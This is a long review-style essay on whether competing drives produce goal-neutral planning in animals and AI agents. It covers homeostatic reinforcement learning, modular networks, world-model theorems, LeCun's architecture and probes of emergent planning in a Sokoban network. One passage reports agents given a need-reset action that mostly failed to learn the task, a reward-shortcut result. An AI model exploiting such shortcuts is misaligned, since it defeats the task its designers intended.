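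Mariam Naqshbandi and William Roberts compared two other species, squirrel monkeys and rats, in 2006. They offered the monkeys a choice between one date and four, and took away their water. Dates make monkeys thirsty, and the water came back much sooner if a monkey took only one. Two monkeys gradually came to choose the single date, although they weren't thirsty when they chose. This change could again be ordinary learning, but rats in a similar experiment with raisins didn't show even that and kept taking the larger amount.

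Humans have this problem too. In 2006, Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff gave some young children salty pretzels, then asked all of them what they would like to have the next day. Children who had not eaten pretzels usually chose pretzels, but thirsty children tended to choose water, although they would probably not be thirsty by then. The ability to plan for an absent need therefore develops with age, later than the drives themselves.

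### Access to the planner

A rat has hunger, thirst, fear, a sex drive, a salt appetite and a need to keep warm, all in one body. In most of the experiments, a rat that knew how to get sugar water could not use this knowledge the first time it was thirsty. This suggests that sharing a body is not enough to give these drives a planner that any of them can use. A need can quickly change the appeal of a nearby cue, but it has little influence on a more distant action until the rat has experienced the action's result while in that state.

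Once a rat has tasted a drink, it can use the same knowledge whether it is hungry or thirsty. This gives some support to the defense of the sufficiency claim that the rat's planner is general and only its connections to the drives are limited. But a planner that can work toward a goal only after the animal has directly experienced what the goal is worth in its current state is less goal-neutral than a person's. The woman in the city can look for a notary because someone told her she needs one. None of the experiments gave rats or jays a goal unrelated to an evolved need, so they cannot show how far such an animal's planner would extend beyond its drives.

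The unevenness suggests that evolution connected particular needs to particular predictions where this was useful, and left the rest to learning. Animals can usually learn safely what a new drink does for their thirst by trying it. A rat that is dangerously short of salt for the first time has less opportunity to experiment, and the taste of salt is a reliable sign of what it needs. Competition between needs would not by itself explain why salt has this advantage.

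If jays can prepare for a future need and rats cannot, it is unlikely to be because jays have more drives. Both must find food and water, avoid predators, reproduce and keep warm. But a jay's food is scarce at times, and the jay survives partly by hiding food and finding it again. This recurring scarcity would explain the jay's foresight better than the number of its needs would.

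## Simulated agents that must keep several needs in balance

A programmer can give a simulated animal one more need without changing its brain or habitat, which no experimenter can do with a jay, and can also choose whether its needs train one learner or several. Much of this work builds on *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014), which proposed that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set points. This proposal combined theories of bodily regulation with reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of learning from reward. Theories of bodily regulation explained why an animal responds when a variable leaves its set point, but not how it learns a long, indirect series of actions to correct the deviation. Reinforcement learning explained how behaviour improves, but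 left open where the reward comes from.

### Drive as a distance

They describe the body as a list of levels hᵢ, such as blood glucose and temperature, each with its own set point hᵢ*. Drive measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The reward for an outcome is the fall in D that it causes, so an outcome that increases D has a negative reward. If n and m are both 2, D is the straight-line distance. If n is larger than m, a large shortfall in one need counts for more than several small ones.

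With n = 4, m = 2 and set points of 5, an agent with a food level of 1 and a water level of 4 has shortfalls of 4 and 1, so D = √(4⁴ + 1⁴) = √257, or about 16.03. One unit of food lowers D to √82, or about 9.06, which gives a reward of about 6.98. One unit of water lowers D only to 16, which gives a reward of about 0.03. If food had been at its set point, the same unit of water would have given a reward of 1.

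Keramati and Gutkin chose n > m > 1 partly to get this effect, because in many experiments one strong need makes rewards for other needs less attractive. A reduced reward can still be the best one available, which fits Burnett and colleagues' finding that hunger reduced mating in male mice only when food was present. The formula also makes agents cautious. An agent four units short of food, with no other needs, gets a reward of 12 from a guaranteed two units, but an average of 8 from an even chance of four units or nothing.

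### From many needs to one reward

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its drive over time, provided that it discounts the future and that its path ends at the set point. Discounting means multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If Dₜ is the drive after t steps, the rewards along such a path add up to

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁.

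Because the starting drive D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, the path that maximizes total discounted reward also minimizes total discounted drive.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and an agent's drive falls from 16 to 0 in three steps, with each reward equal to the drop in drive. If the drive goes 16, 4, 1, 0, the rewards are 12, 3 and 1, and their discounted total is 13.75. If it goes 16, 15, 12, 0, the rewards are 1, 3 and 12, and their discounted total is 5.5. Without discounting, both paths earn 16, although the second leaves the agent hungry for longer. Keramati and Gutkin suggest this is one reason animals discount rewards.

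The second condition matters for agents with short lives. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) derives a version of the formula for episodes that can stop at any step. In this version, the drive at the last step counts 1/(1 − γ) times as much as it would in the discounted sum of drives, or ten times as much if γ is 0.9. An agent may therefore earn the most reward by ending in good condition, even if it was in worse condition along the way. Under this formula, the total reward can never exceed the drive the agent started with.

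The proof does not depend on how many needs go into D. A single reward can train an agent on any set of needs that a drive function can summarise, so "many drives" and "one reward" can describe the same agent. If having many drives makes a difference, it must be because of where and when the agent combines them.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree that a single reward can cover any number of drives, but argue that some needs have the wrong form for one. Bodily variables have lethal limits, so a need may be a condition to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. Suppose a meadow yields ten mouthfuls a day with a 2 per cent risk of death, and a thicket yields four mouthfuls with no risk. If an animal must keep its average risk to 1 per cent, it gets the most food by spending half its days in each.

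No fixed penalty for risk makes this mixture the single best choice. If the penalty is less than three mouthfuls per percentage point of risk, the meadow is always better, and if it is more, the thicket is. At exactly three, the two places tie and every mixture is equally good, including one that breaks the limit. This exception applies to limits on averages, and Keramati and Gutkin's result still holds for drives that work like distances.

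### What scalarisation hides

A designer could instead give each need its own drive and its own reward. For the agent with a food level of 1 and a water level of 4, one unit of food would lower the food drive from 16 to 9 and earn a reward of 7. One unit of water would lower the water drive from 1 to 0 and earn a reward of 1. Food would then earn seven times as much as water, compared with more than 200 times when both needs share one reward.

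Combining the needs into one reward can also erase information. Suppose the agent has a food level of 2 and a water level of 3, and eats a salty snack that adds one unit of food and removes one unit of water. Its shortfalls change from 3 and 2 to 2 and 3, so D stays the same and the combined reward is 0. With separate rewards, the snack earns 5 for food and −5 for water. A learner that receives only the 0 can't tell from it that the snack provides food, which would be useful to know when the agent is hungry but not thirsty.

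### One learner or four

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared agents that combine their needs before learning with agents that combine them afterwards. Their simulated world was a grid with four resources, each most plentiful around its own centre, with the centres ten squares apart. At each step the agent sensed the resources in the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels, then moved one square. The levels started at 0.5, below their set points of 5, and fell slowly unless the agent found more of the right resource. Each agent learned over a single life of 30,000 steps.

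Both kinds of agent learned Q-values, which estimate the total discounted reward that will follow if an agent takes a certain action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The first kind had one network, which learned from the combined reward with n = 4 and m = 2. The second had four smaller networks, one per need, and each learned only from the reward for that need. To choose a move, this agent added the four Q-values for each direction and usually took the direction with the highest total. The two designs had the same number of adjustable weights, about 1.09 million.

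An agent can find a compromise without planning by adding the Q-values for its needs. Suppose it has three moves, with Q-values of 5, 0 and 4 for hunger and 0, 4 and 3 for thirst. The totals are 5, 4 and 7, so the agent makes the third move, which it would not have chosen for either need alone. The woman in the city could choose the tram stop with a noodle stall on the canal bank in the same way if she had already learned how good it was for hunger and for curiosity. Otherwise, she would need to look ahead.

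Under this rule, each network learns as if it alone will choose all later moves. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars pointed out in 2003 that this can make the whole agent perform worse than it could.

Dulberg and colleagues found three advantages for the agent with separate networks. The first was that it needed less random exploration. Learners of this type usually begin by moving at random and gradually do so less often. The single network did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps, but the four networks did at least as well as the best single network even when the period lasted only one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need makes the agent explore in ways that help with the others. When the agent goes to food because it is hungry, for instance, the network for thirst learns about places it would not have led the agent to.

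The agent with four networks also brought its levels under control sooner, while the single-network agent overshot its set points at first. Halfway through each run, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value the agents had never experienced. The agent with four networks kept its other three levels steady, but the single-network agent's other levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

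The same team's fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that separate learners also coped better with changing environments and larger numbers of needs. It attributes these advantages to more efficient representations and to the way pursuing one need leads the agent to explore in ways that help it meet the others.

Part of the result with the fixed level probably comes from the reward formula. A level of 20 is 15 away from its set point, and 15⁴ is 50,625, which dominates the sum inside D. Correcting a shortfall of one unit in another need then lowers D from about 225.002 to 225, for a reward of about 0.002 instead of 1. The single network therefore lost almost all its reward for looking after the other three needs, while the separate rewards did not change. Training a single network on the sum of the four separate rewards could show how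 much the separate networks contribute.

Work by Metoyer gives some support to the explanation for the exploration result. Metoyer trained single-network agents with needs for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Two of these needs directly rewarded steps in the task, and after Metoyer accounted for this, the needs did not improve exploration. Having several needs may therefore help exploration only when each need has its own learner, although the two studies used different tasks and learning methods.

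### Four drives without a shared planner

In Dulberg and colleagues' agents, four drives compete for control of one body, and the better design gives each drive a separate learner. The agent arbitrates among the drives by adding four numbers. No shared planner appears, and the agent stays alive without one. This counts against the idea that competing drives are enough to produce a goal-neutral planner. One would also expect this result if planners arise from varied problems, since these agents had several drives but a simple world.

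The design without sharing did better with the same number of weights, but this is weak evidence against the argument that sharing machinery saves parameters, because these agents had little to share. To find food, an agent had to move towards squares with more food, and knowing where the water was did not help. In a world with walls, doors and keys, the same knowledge of routes would help an agent meet every need, and four separate networks would each have to learn it.

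A planner also had little chance to develop in this experiment. The designers decided in advance whether the needs would share a network, and neither agent had a separate world model for trying out actions. Planning ahead would also have helped very little, because Dulberg and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.5, the value at which the single network performed best. With that setting, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one.

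They also did not test whether either agent could take on a new goal. One could test this by including a fifth resource from the start and attaching a need to it only after training. An agent with a goal-neutral planner would go straight to where it had seen the resource, while an agent that had learned only Q-values for the original needs would have to learn again.

### One policy for the whole body

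Later researchers have mostly used a single learner. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews agents that receive camera images and readings of their internal state, and control their bodies through continuous movements. Such an agent learns one policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. It gets no reward for walking, but it learns to move its whole body because it cannot reach food otherwise. Yoshida's team has also used the method on a real robot.

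Other work models time as continuous. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes an agent that learns to gather resources for several needs while accounting for the effort its actions require. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon and colleagues (2024) deliberately used one learner for two resources, unlike Dulberg and colleagues. They also report an earlier finding that simply rewarding an agent for capturing food did not make it regulate its internal state.

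These policies can switch between goals because their inputs include the agent's internal levels, so the same network can send a hungry agent to food and a thirsty one to water. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the inputs can also include a partner's internal state. But an agent can learn to respond to a low water level without having any mechanism for accepting an unrelated goal, such as carrying a stone to a particular square.

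A homeostatic agent can also prepare for a need before it arises. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature was large on the first day but gradually disappeared by the eighth. When the cue came without the alcohol, the rats' temperature rose above normal, so their bodies had begun to respond to the cue itself. In the simulation, the agent could start warming itself when the cue appeared or do nothing, and it learned by trial and error that warming kept it closer to its set point. Like the computer model of food-hiding birds, this simulation shows that an animal can act for a future need without imagining the future.

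Needs lead an agent to learn a skill mainly when the environment makes them hard to satisfy without it. Metoyer's agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When Metoyer gave them an extra action that reset their needs to zero, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Most of the agents kept acting close to randomly rather than settling on a more rewarding alternative. An agent that never reached the goal could receive a reward of at most 0.75 in an episode, and on every layout Metoyer checked, some successful route yielded more. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the extra action was enough to restore learning in every run of one version of the task.

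### Predicting what an action will do for the body

Most homeostatic agents learn the value of actions directly, but Keramati and Gutkin also describe one with a small world model. It learns what each action produces and calculates the reward from the current state of its body. Suppose a lever produces salty water that raises the salt level by 2, and the set point is 5. With n = 4 and m = 2 as before, an agent with a salt level of 5 predicts that D will rise from 0 to 4, so it values the lever at −4. If its salt level drops to 2, it predicts that D will fall from 9 to 1, so it values the lever at 8. The value changes sign at once, as it did for Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats, without the extra term that Zhang and colleagues had to add to their formula.

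For this to work before digestion, the animal must predict from taste what a food or drink will do to its body. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that thirsty animals learn to work for water they can drink but not for water that goes directly into the stomach, although both relieve thirst. They also suggest that animals like saccharin because its taste makes them overestimate how nourishing it is. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez and colleagues, 2023) applies the same framework to the appetite for salt and to the dopamine signals that salty tastes produce.

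However, this agent is more flexible than real rats. If it learned while hungry that a lever produced sugar water, it could calculate how the drink would affect its thirst and press the lever the first time it was thirsty, whereas Dickinson and Dawson's rats first had to try the drink while thirsty. An agent without a world model is less flexible than rats, because it would have to relearn the value of the salt lever. Neither version of the theory therefore describes rats fully.

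When such a model looks further ahead, it can be used to plan for several needs at once. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) gave an agent hunger, thirst and a need for air, and placed it on a six-by-six grid with food and water. To plan, the agent considered all 125 possible sequences of three actions and favoured those likely to bring its body close to a preferred state. It also learned how its unreliable sensory signals related to the state of its body and the grid.

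Grimbly and colleagues studied how such an agent should divide its attention. When it attended equally to every internal signal, each reading was correct 65 per cent of the time, and the agent survived 20 per cent of its trials. When it attended mainly to the need that seemed most urgent, its reading of that need was correct 90 per cent of the time and its other readings 57 per cent, and survival rose to 41 per cent. Attending to the least urgent need was worse than attending equally to all of them. The needs therefore compete over what the agent perceives as well as what it does. Because the designers supplied the planner, the experiment shows how several drives can use a planner but doesn't show that drives would give rise to one.

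Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, designed a planner with no reward at all. In their example, a honey badger must bring honey and flowers to a friend, find a key to open a mountain pass, and drink often enough to stay alive. For each goal g and starting point x, the planner calculates κ(x), the highest probability of reaching the goal without breaking a constraint such as the need to avoid death:

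κ(x) = maxₐ [f_g·f_c + (1 − f_g)·f_c·Σ P(x′|x, a)·κ(x′)].

Here f_g is the probability that action a achieves the goal now, f_c is the probability that it breaks no constraint, and P(x′|x, a) is the probability that it leads from x to x′. If the badger must cross three squares to reach a lake, each with a 10 per cent risk of death, κ is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

A network trained on a combined reward has its goals built into its Q-values, so changing the reward can make those values useless. Ringstrom and Schrater's planner keeps its knowledge of the world separate from its goals, and can reuse its solutions for reaching particular places when the task changes. It handles the errand for a friend the same way as the trip to the lake, even though the errand meets no bodily need. If the badger never got thirsty, the planner would have one fewer constraint but could still accept the same range of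 other goals.

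## Networks that serve many goals without drives or a body

Ringstrom and Schrater's honey badger could take on new goals because its designers kept its goals separate from its knowledge. Circuits and networks that had many goals, but no needs and no body to keep alive, can help us see whether this separation can develop by itself and whether drives play any part in it.

### Goals that change but share parts

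In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of small logic circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, each either on or off. A program scored each circuit by how often it gave the right answer, copied the best ones with random changes to their wiring, and repeated this for many generations. One goal was to compute

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W),

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The other goal had OR in place of AND. If X is on and the other three inputs are off, for example, only the first comparison is true, so the right answer is "off" for the AND goal and "on" for the OR goal. Both goals require the same two comparisons and differ only in how a circuit should combine them.

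Kashtan and Alon mostly got tangled circuits when they evolved them under a goal that never changed. When they switched between the two goals every 20 generations, the circuits evolved a separate module for each comparison and another that combined the results. The population adapted quickly after a switch because a small change to the last module was enough to turn AND into OR. Neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an artificial eight-pixel retina also became modular when their goals varied in this way.

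Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later found the same effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009). *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review of these experiments, reports that goals that changed at random did not produce modules, and that modularity declined once the goals stopped changing. Having several goals therefore produced modules only if the goals shared subproblems.

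Modules can also evolve under a fixed goal if selection favours short connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used the same retina problem but kept the goal fixed for 25,000 generations. In half of their runs they selected networks only for right answers, and in the other half they also selected for short connections, since long ones take more material and energy in a brain. They measured modularity with a score, Q, that compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. Networks selected only for right answers had a typical Q of 0.18, and those also selected for short connections had 0.42, about as high as the best result with varying goals. The left and right halves of the retina fed separate modules in 56 per cent of the runs that also selected for short connections and in none of the others.

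The modular networks also adapted to a new goal faster. Clune and colleagues took networks that had learned to detect objects on both sides of the retina and began selecting them for detecting an object on either side. Networks with a wiring cost typically needed 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others. When the two goals were swapped, they needed 12 generations instead of about 220. Networks can therefore develop a structure that easily takes on a related goal without a history of changing goals, although combining changing goals with a wiring cost produced the most modular networks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a similar effect in networks trained on rewards. As the penalty on connections rose, the networks developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement, but too high a penalty ruined their performance.

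The effect of varying goals also depends on details of the simulation. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals produce modules if each mutation multiplies a connection's strength by a random number, but not if it adds a random number to that strength. Multiplication leaves a very weak connection weak, so unneeded connections tend to stay close to zero. In the simulations reported in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target kept alternating, but modularity did not increase under any settings. *Why don't the modules dominate* (2018) also points out that it is unclear how often natural environments change in a modular way.

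None of these circuits had a planner or received its goal as an input, so each could serve only the one goal built into its wiring. Modules made it easier for evolution to adapt a circuit to a new goal, but the change still required new mutations.

### One network for fifteen tasks

A network can switch between goals without any change to its weights if one of its inputs specifies the current task. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a single network this way on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, used 15 such tasks to find out which parts of the network the tasks shared. These were recurrent networks, whose activity at each moment feeds back into their activity at the next. In one task, the network received a direction on a circle,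 held it in memory, and then responded in that direction. In another, it had to respond in the opposite direction. The network learned many tasks from a single loss, the squared difference between its output and the correct output.

Driscoll and colleagues measured reuse in two ways. They first divided each task into stages, such as receiving the direction, remembering it and responding. For each unit in the network, they calculated how much its activity varied with the stimulus during each stage, then grouped units and stages with similar patterns. Stages that required the same kind of computation mostly relied on the same group of units, even when they belonged to different tasks. Untrained networks did not show this pattern.

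Two tasks could use the same units in different ways, so Driscoll and colleagues also looked for shared fixed points, patterns of activity that stay the same once the network reaches them. To remember a direction, the network used a ring of fixed points, with a different place on the ring for each direction. The researchers then gradually changed the network's input from that of task A to that of task B:

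u(α) = (1 − α)·u_A + α·u_B,

with α rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. If the fixed points moved smoothly from their positions in one task to their positions in the other, the researchers concluded that both tasks used the same mechanism. The memory ring passed this test for several pairs of tasks. In other pairs, the fixed points jumped, which suggests separate mechanisms but doesn't prove it, because a different route between the two inputs might have been smooth.

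Experiments that silenced parts of the network support the idea that tasks share those parts. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced a group of units active during delayed responses, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. The network still registered the direction normally but could no longer turn its memory into a response. Silencing another group impaired tasks that required a response in the opposite direction and had little effect on tasks that required one in the same direction. Yang and colleagues had found the same pattern in their network.

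The shared parts also made new tasks easier to learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on every task except one, which required remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one. They then froze the networks, including the roughly 65,000 connections between units, and trained only the 256 numbers that connected the new task's input to the units. The networks learned the task quickly. Networks that had practised only two other tasks, one that required the opposite direction and one that required memory, did about as well. Without practice at responding in the opposite direction, networks learned slowly or failed. Yang and colleagues had sometimes avoided training by combining the inputs of familiar tasks. To get a delayed opposite response, for instance, one can add the inputs for an immediate opposite response and a delayed normal response, then subtract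 the input for an immediate normal response.

Two of the tasks still shared fixed points when Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times as large on them. The researchers think the main cause is that the tasks have subproblems in common, though the way gradient descent works may also contribute. This supports the part of Wentworth's argument about subproblems more than the part about compactness, according to which networks share parts because they have few units to spare.

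These networks are more flexible than Kashtan and Alon's circuits, but their tasks never required them to plan a series of actions to reach an outcome. The task input only selected a rule for turning a stimulus into a response, whereas a planner's goal can specify any state of the world to bring about.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to reach many goals must have learned a model of its world, whatever its design or training. Their theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. The probability p that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. The theorem also assumes that the agent always does the same thing given the same history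 and goal.

A goal in the theorem is a sequence of things to achieve, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to some maximum depth, the agent must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent).

This is a regret bound, which limits how much worse the agent can do than the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

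The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals and observing which it pursues. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 30 per cent of the time. The agent must push the door ten times, and it can aim for the door to open either at most r times or more than r times. Each option starts with a different action, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen. When r is 2, the door has a 62 per cent chance of opening more than twice, so an optimal agent chooses "more than 2". When r is 3, the door has a 65 per cent chance of opening at most three times, so the agent switches to "at most 3". Anyone who sees the agent switch at this point can work out, without pushing the door, that it opens between about 26 and 36 per cent of the time.

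Longer sequences of attempts give more precise estimates. An agent that sometimes chooses badly makes the switching point less clear, but Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ still satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, when δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 101 and about 0.02 for n = 1,001. Repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers a complete world model from the agent's choices.

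Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can make choices that reveal nothing definite about the probabilities. If it has a single push to open one of two doors, it only has to know which is more likely to open. It could make the same choice whether the probabilities were 90 and 10 per cent or 30 and 20 per cent.

An agent with one goal also reveals much less about its world than an agent with many. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a single reward contains N log₂ m bits of information about a world with N states and m actions. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, for which the formula gives about 46 bits. A full description of such a world can require 1,900 probabilities,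 and 46 bits is too few to store even one of them at the precision computers normally use. However, the formula measures only what the policy reveals, and an agent might know more than it needs for its one goal.

#### A world model without a separate planner

The theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table that lists a good action for every combination of situation and goal would meet the regret bound, and one could extract the world's probabilities from it by the same method, although the table never predicts or searches. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The theorem also assumes that the agent can already serve many goals, so it cannot explain how an agent acquires that ability.

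The proof by Richens and colleagues needs only a small set of simple either-or goals, yet the resulting world model contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in that world. They suggest that an animal would need to learn this model if it had to get such choices right at the first attempt, perhaps because a mistake would be fatal. The pressure they propose does not require scarce resources or a complicated social life, and the theorem does not require the goals to come from drives.

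Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that the regret bound is unrealistic if it has to hold for goals of every depth. They prove that an imperfect agent whose actions depend only on its goal and the current state will always violate the bound on some sufficiently long goal. Small errors compound, so an agent that is 99 per cent as likely as the best agent to complete each of 100 independent steps is only 37 per cent as likely to complete them all.

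This objection is weaker than it may appear, because the original theorem requires the bound only up to a chosen depth. Richens and colleagues also recovered a world model with a low average error from a simulated agent that failed completely at some goals. But Lu and colleagues are right that real agents know some parts of their world much better than others. Their alternative guarantees the accuracy of one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. In its basic version, however, the tester must already know the true probability to confirm that the agent's estimate is accurate.

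*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can't fully observe, both of which the original assumptions excluded. An agent therefore cannot avoid learning about its world by randomising its actions, although randomness makes the model harder to recover. The paper also shows that choices between just two sequences are enough.

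A remaining objection concerns what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model. In a discussion of *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem*, a commenter suggests that a program could mix modelling and planning so thoroughly that nobody could identify a separate world model. The theorem would still apply to such a program if it reached enough goals, so it can't show whether an agent has one planner that it can use for different goals or a large collection of overlapping skills.

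### Planners with a replaceable goal

Engineers can avoid this uncertainty by building the planner themselves. In a position paper, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2022), then at Meta, proposed an architecture for machines that would learn and plan more like animals do. One module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts future states, and a cost module calculates what LeCun calls "discomfort". An actor module searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost, and a short-term memory stores past states with their costs. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the sixth module, the configurator, as a kind of executive that sets up the others for each task.

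The cost module has a fixed part and a part that learns. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* compares the fixed costs, which LeCun calls intrinsic, to hunger, thirst, pain and fear. The learned part, called the critic, helps the machine pursue particular goals, such as reaching a place or building a tool. The total cost of a predicted state s is

C(s) = Σ uᵢ·ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ·TCⱼ(s),

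where each IC is an intrinsic cost and each TC is a cost that the critic has learned to predict. The configurator can change the weights u and v to suit the task without changing the world model.

The planner in LeCun's machine would be goal-neutral because the actor can work with any cost the cost module supplies, not because the machine would have several drives. It would accept the same range of goals if engineers removed every intrinsic cost but one. The design leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a complicated task into subgoals, which is the question most worth answering for someone who wants to know how a goal-neutral planner could arise.

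In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) experimented with planners that keep the goal separate from the world model. They used four world models, each for a different simulated environment. In one environment a robot arm moves a cube, and in another the agent has to push a T-shaped block into position. Each model had learned from recordings to predict how its environment would change after a given action, with no rewards for completing tasks. Liu and colleagues froze the models, which prevented further learning.

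The goal is an image of how things should look at the end. The planner represents images as lists of numbers and chooses the next five actions by repeated guessing. It tries 300 possible sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict the result of each, and keeps the 30 whose results are closest to a target, which by default is the goal image. It then generates new sequences similar to those 30 and repeats the process up to 30 times. Engineers can give the planner a new goal by giving it a new image.

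This works poorly for distant goals, even if the world model is perfect. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that can move only along the curve y = x² and wants to reach the point (2, 4). At x = −1.5, its squared distance from the goal is about 15. As the agent moves towards the goal, the squared distance rises to 18 at x = −1 and 20 at x = 0 before falling. A planner that tries to reduce the distance but looks only a few steps ahead will therefore get stuck.

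Liu and colleagues solved this by giving the planner a series of nearby targets. Their method searches the recordings for a stretch that begins with an image similar to the current one and ends with an image similar to the goal, then uses the image five steps into that stretch as the next target. With the same world models and search procedure, the average success rate across the four environments rose from 9.2 to 59.8 per cent. Two rounds of search with a nearby target did better than 30 rounds with the final one, so more searching could not make up for a badly chosen target. The planner can use these intermediate targets because they have the same form as final goals, as in Wentworth's example of the route to Seattle.

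These models learned without drives, and each can serve many goals within its own environment. But engineers wrote the search procedure and the rule for choosing targets, so the experiment doesn't show that such a planner can arise by itself. Some methods also succeeded with little planning. When Liu and colleagues copied the actions from the most similar recording, without using the world model to predict anything, the agent succeeded 83.0 per cent of the time. Using the model to choose among recorded actions raised this only to 83.8 per cent. The model helped more when they first moved the agent away from its usual starting position, raising success from 65.6 to 72.3 per cent, because the recorded actions no longer fitted the situation as well.

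## Game-playing networks that learn to plan from one reward

Liu and colleagues had to write the search procedure for their planners, but some game-playing networks have developed one during training, from one fixed reward and without competing drives. The best-studied case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

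Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that played on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets. It received a single fixed reward that added 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, subtracted 1 for pushing one off, added 10 for finishing the level and subtracted 0.01 at every step. After 250 million steps of training on 900,000 levels, the network solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen before.

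Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in 2019. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers, called activations, for each square in each of three layers. The network updates this memory three times before every move, in steps called ticks. The designers gave it no world model or search procedure. Guez and colleagues found that networks of this kind behaved as if they planned, but a large collection of rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

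### Reading the plan

To look for a plan inside the network, Bush and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. For each possible answer k, a probe computes

score(k) = w_k · g,

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. It then picks the answer with the highest score. A probe that only multiplies and adds can't work out much for itself, so if it predicts well, the network has probably already done the work.

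For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe used only the 32 activations for its own square, yet it predicted these moves far better than a probe that received the board itself. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped.

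Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stored its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes that predicted the player's move a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better with all of a layer's activations than with the board. The plan is therefore more like a map with arrows than a list of directions. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the network often had a complete plan very early in a level.

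### Signs of search

The arrows changed from tick to tick. Some routes grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and the two kinds often met in the middle. A twelve-square route that grew by one square per tick from each end would take six ticks instead of twelve. The network could also extend several routes in the same tick.

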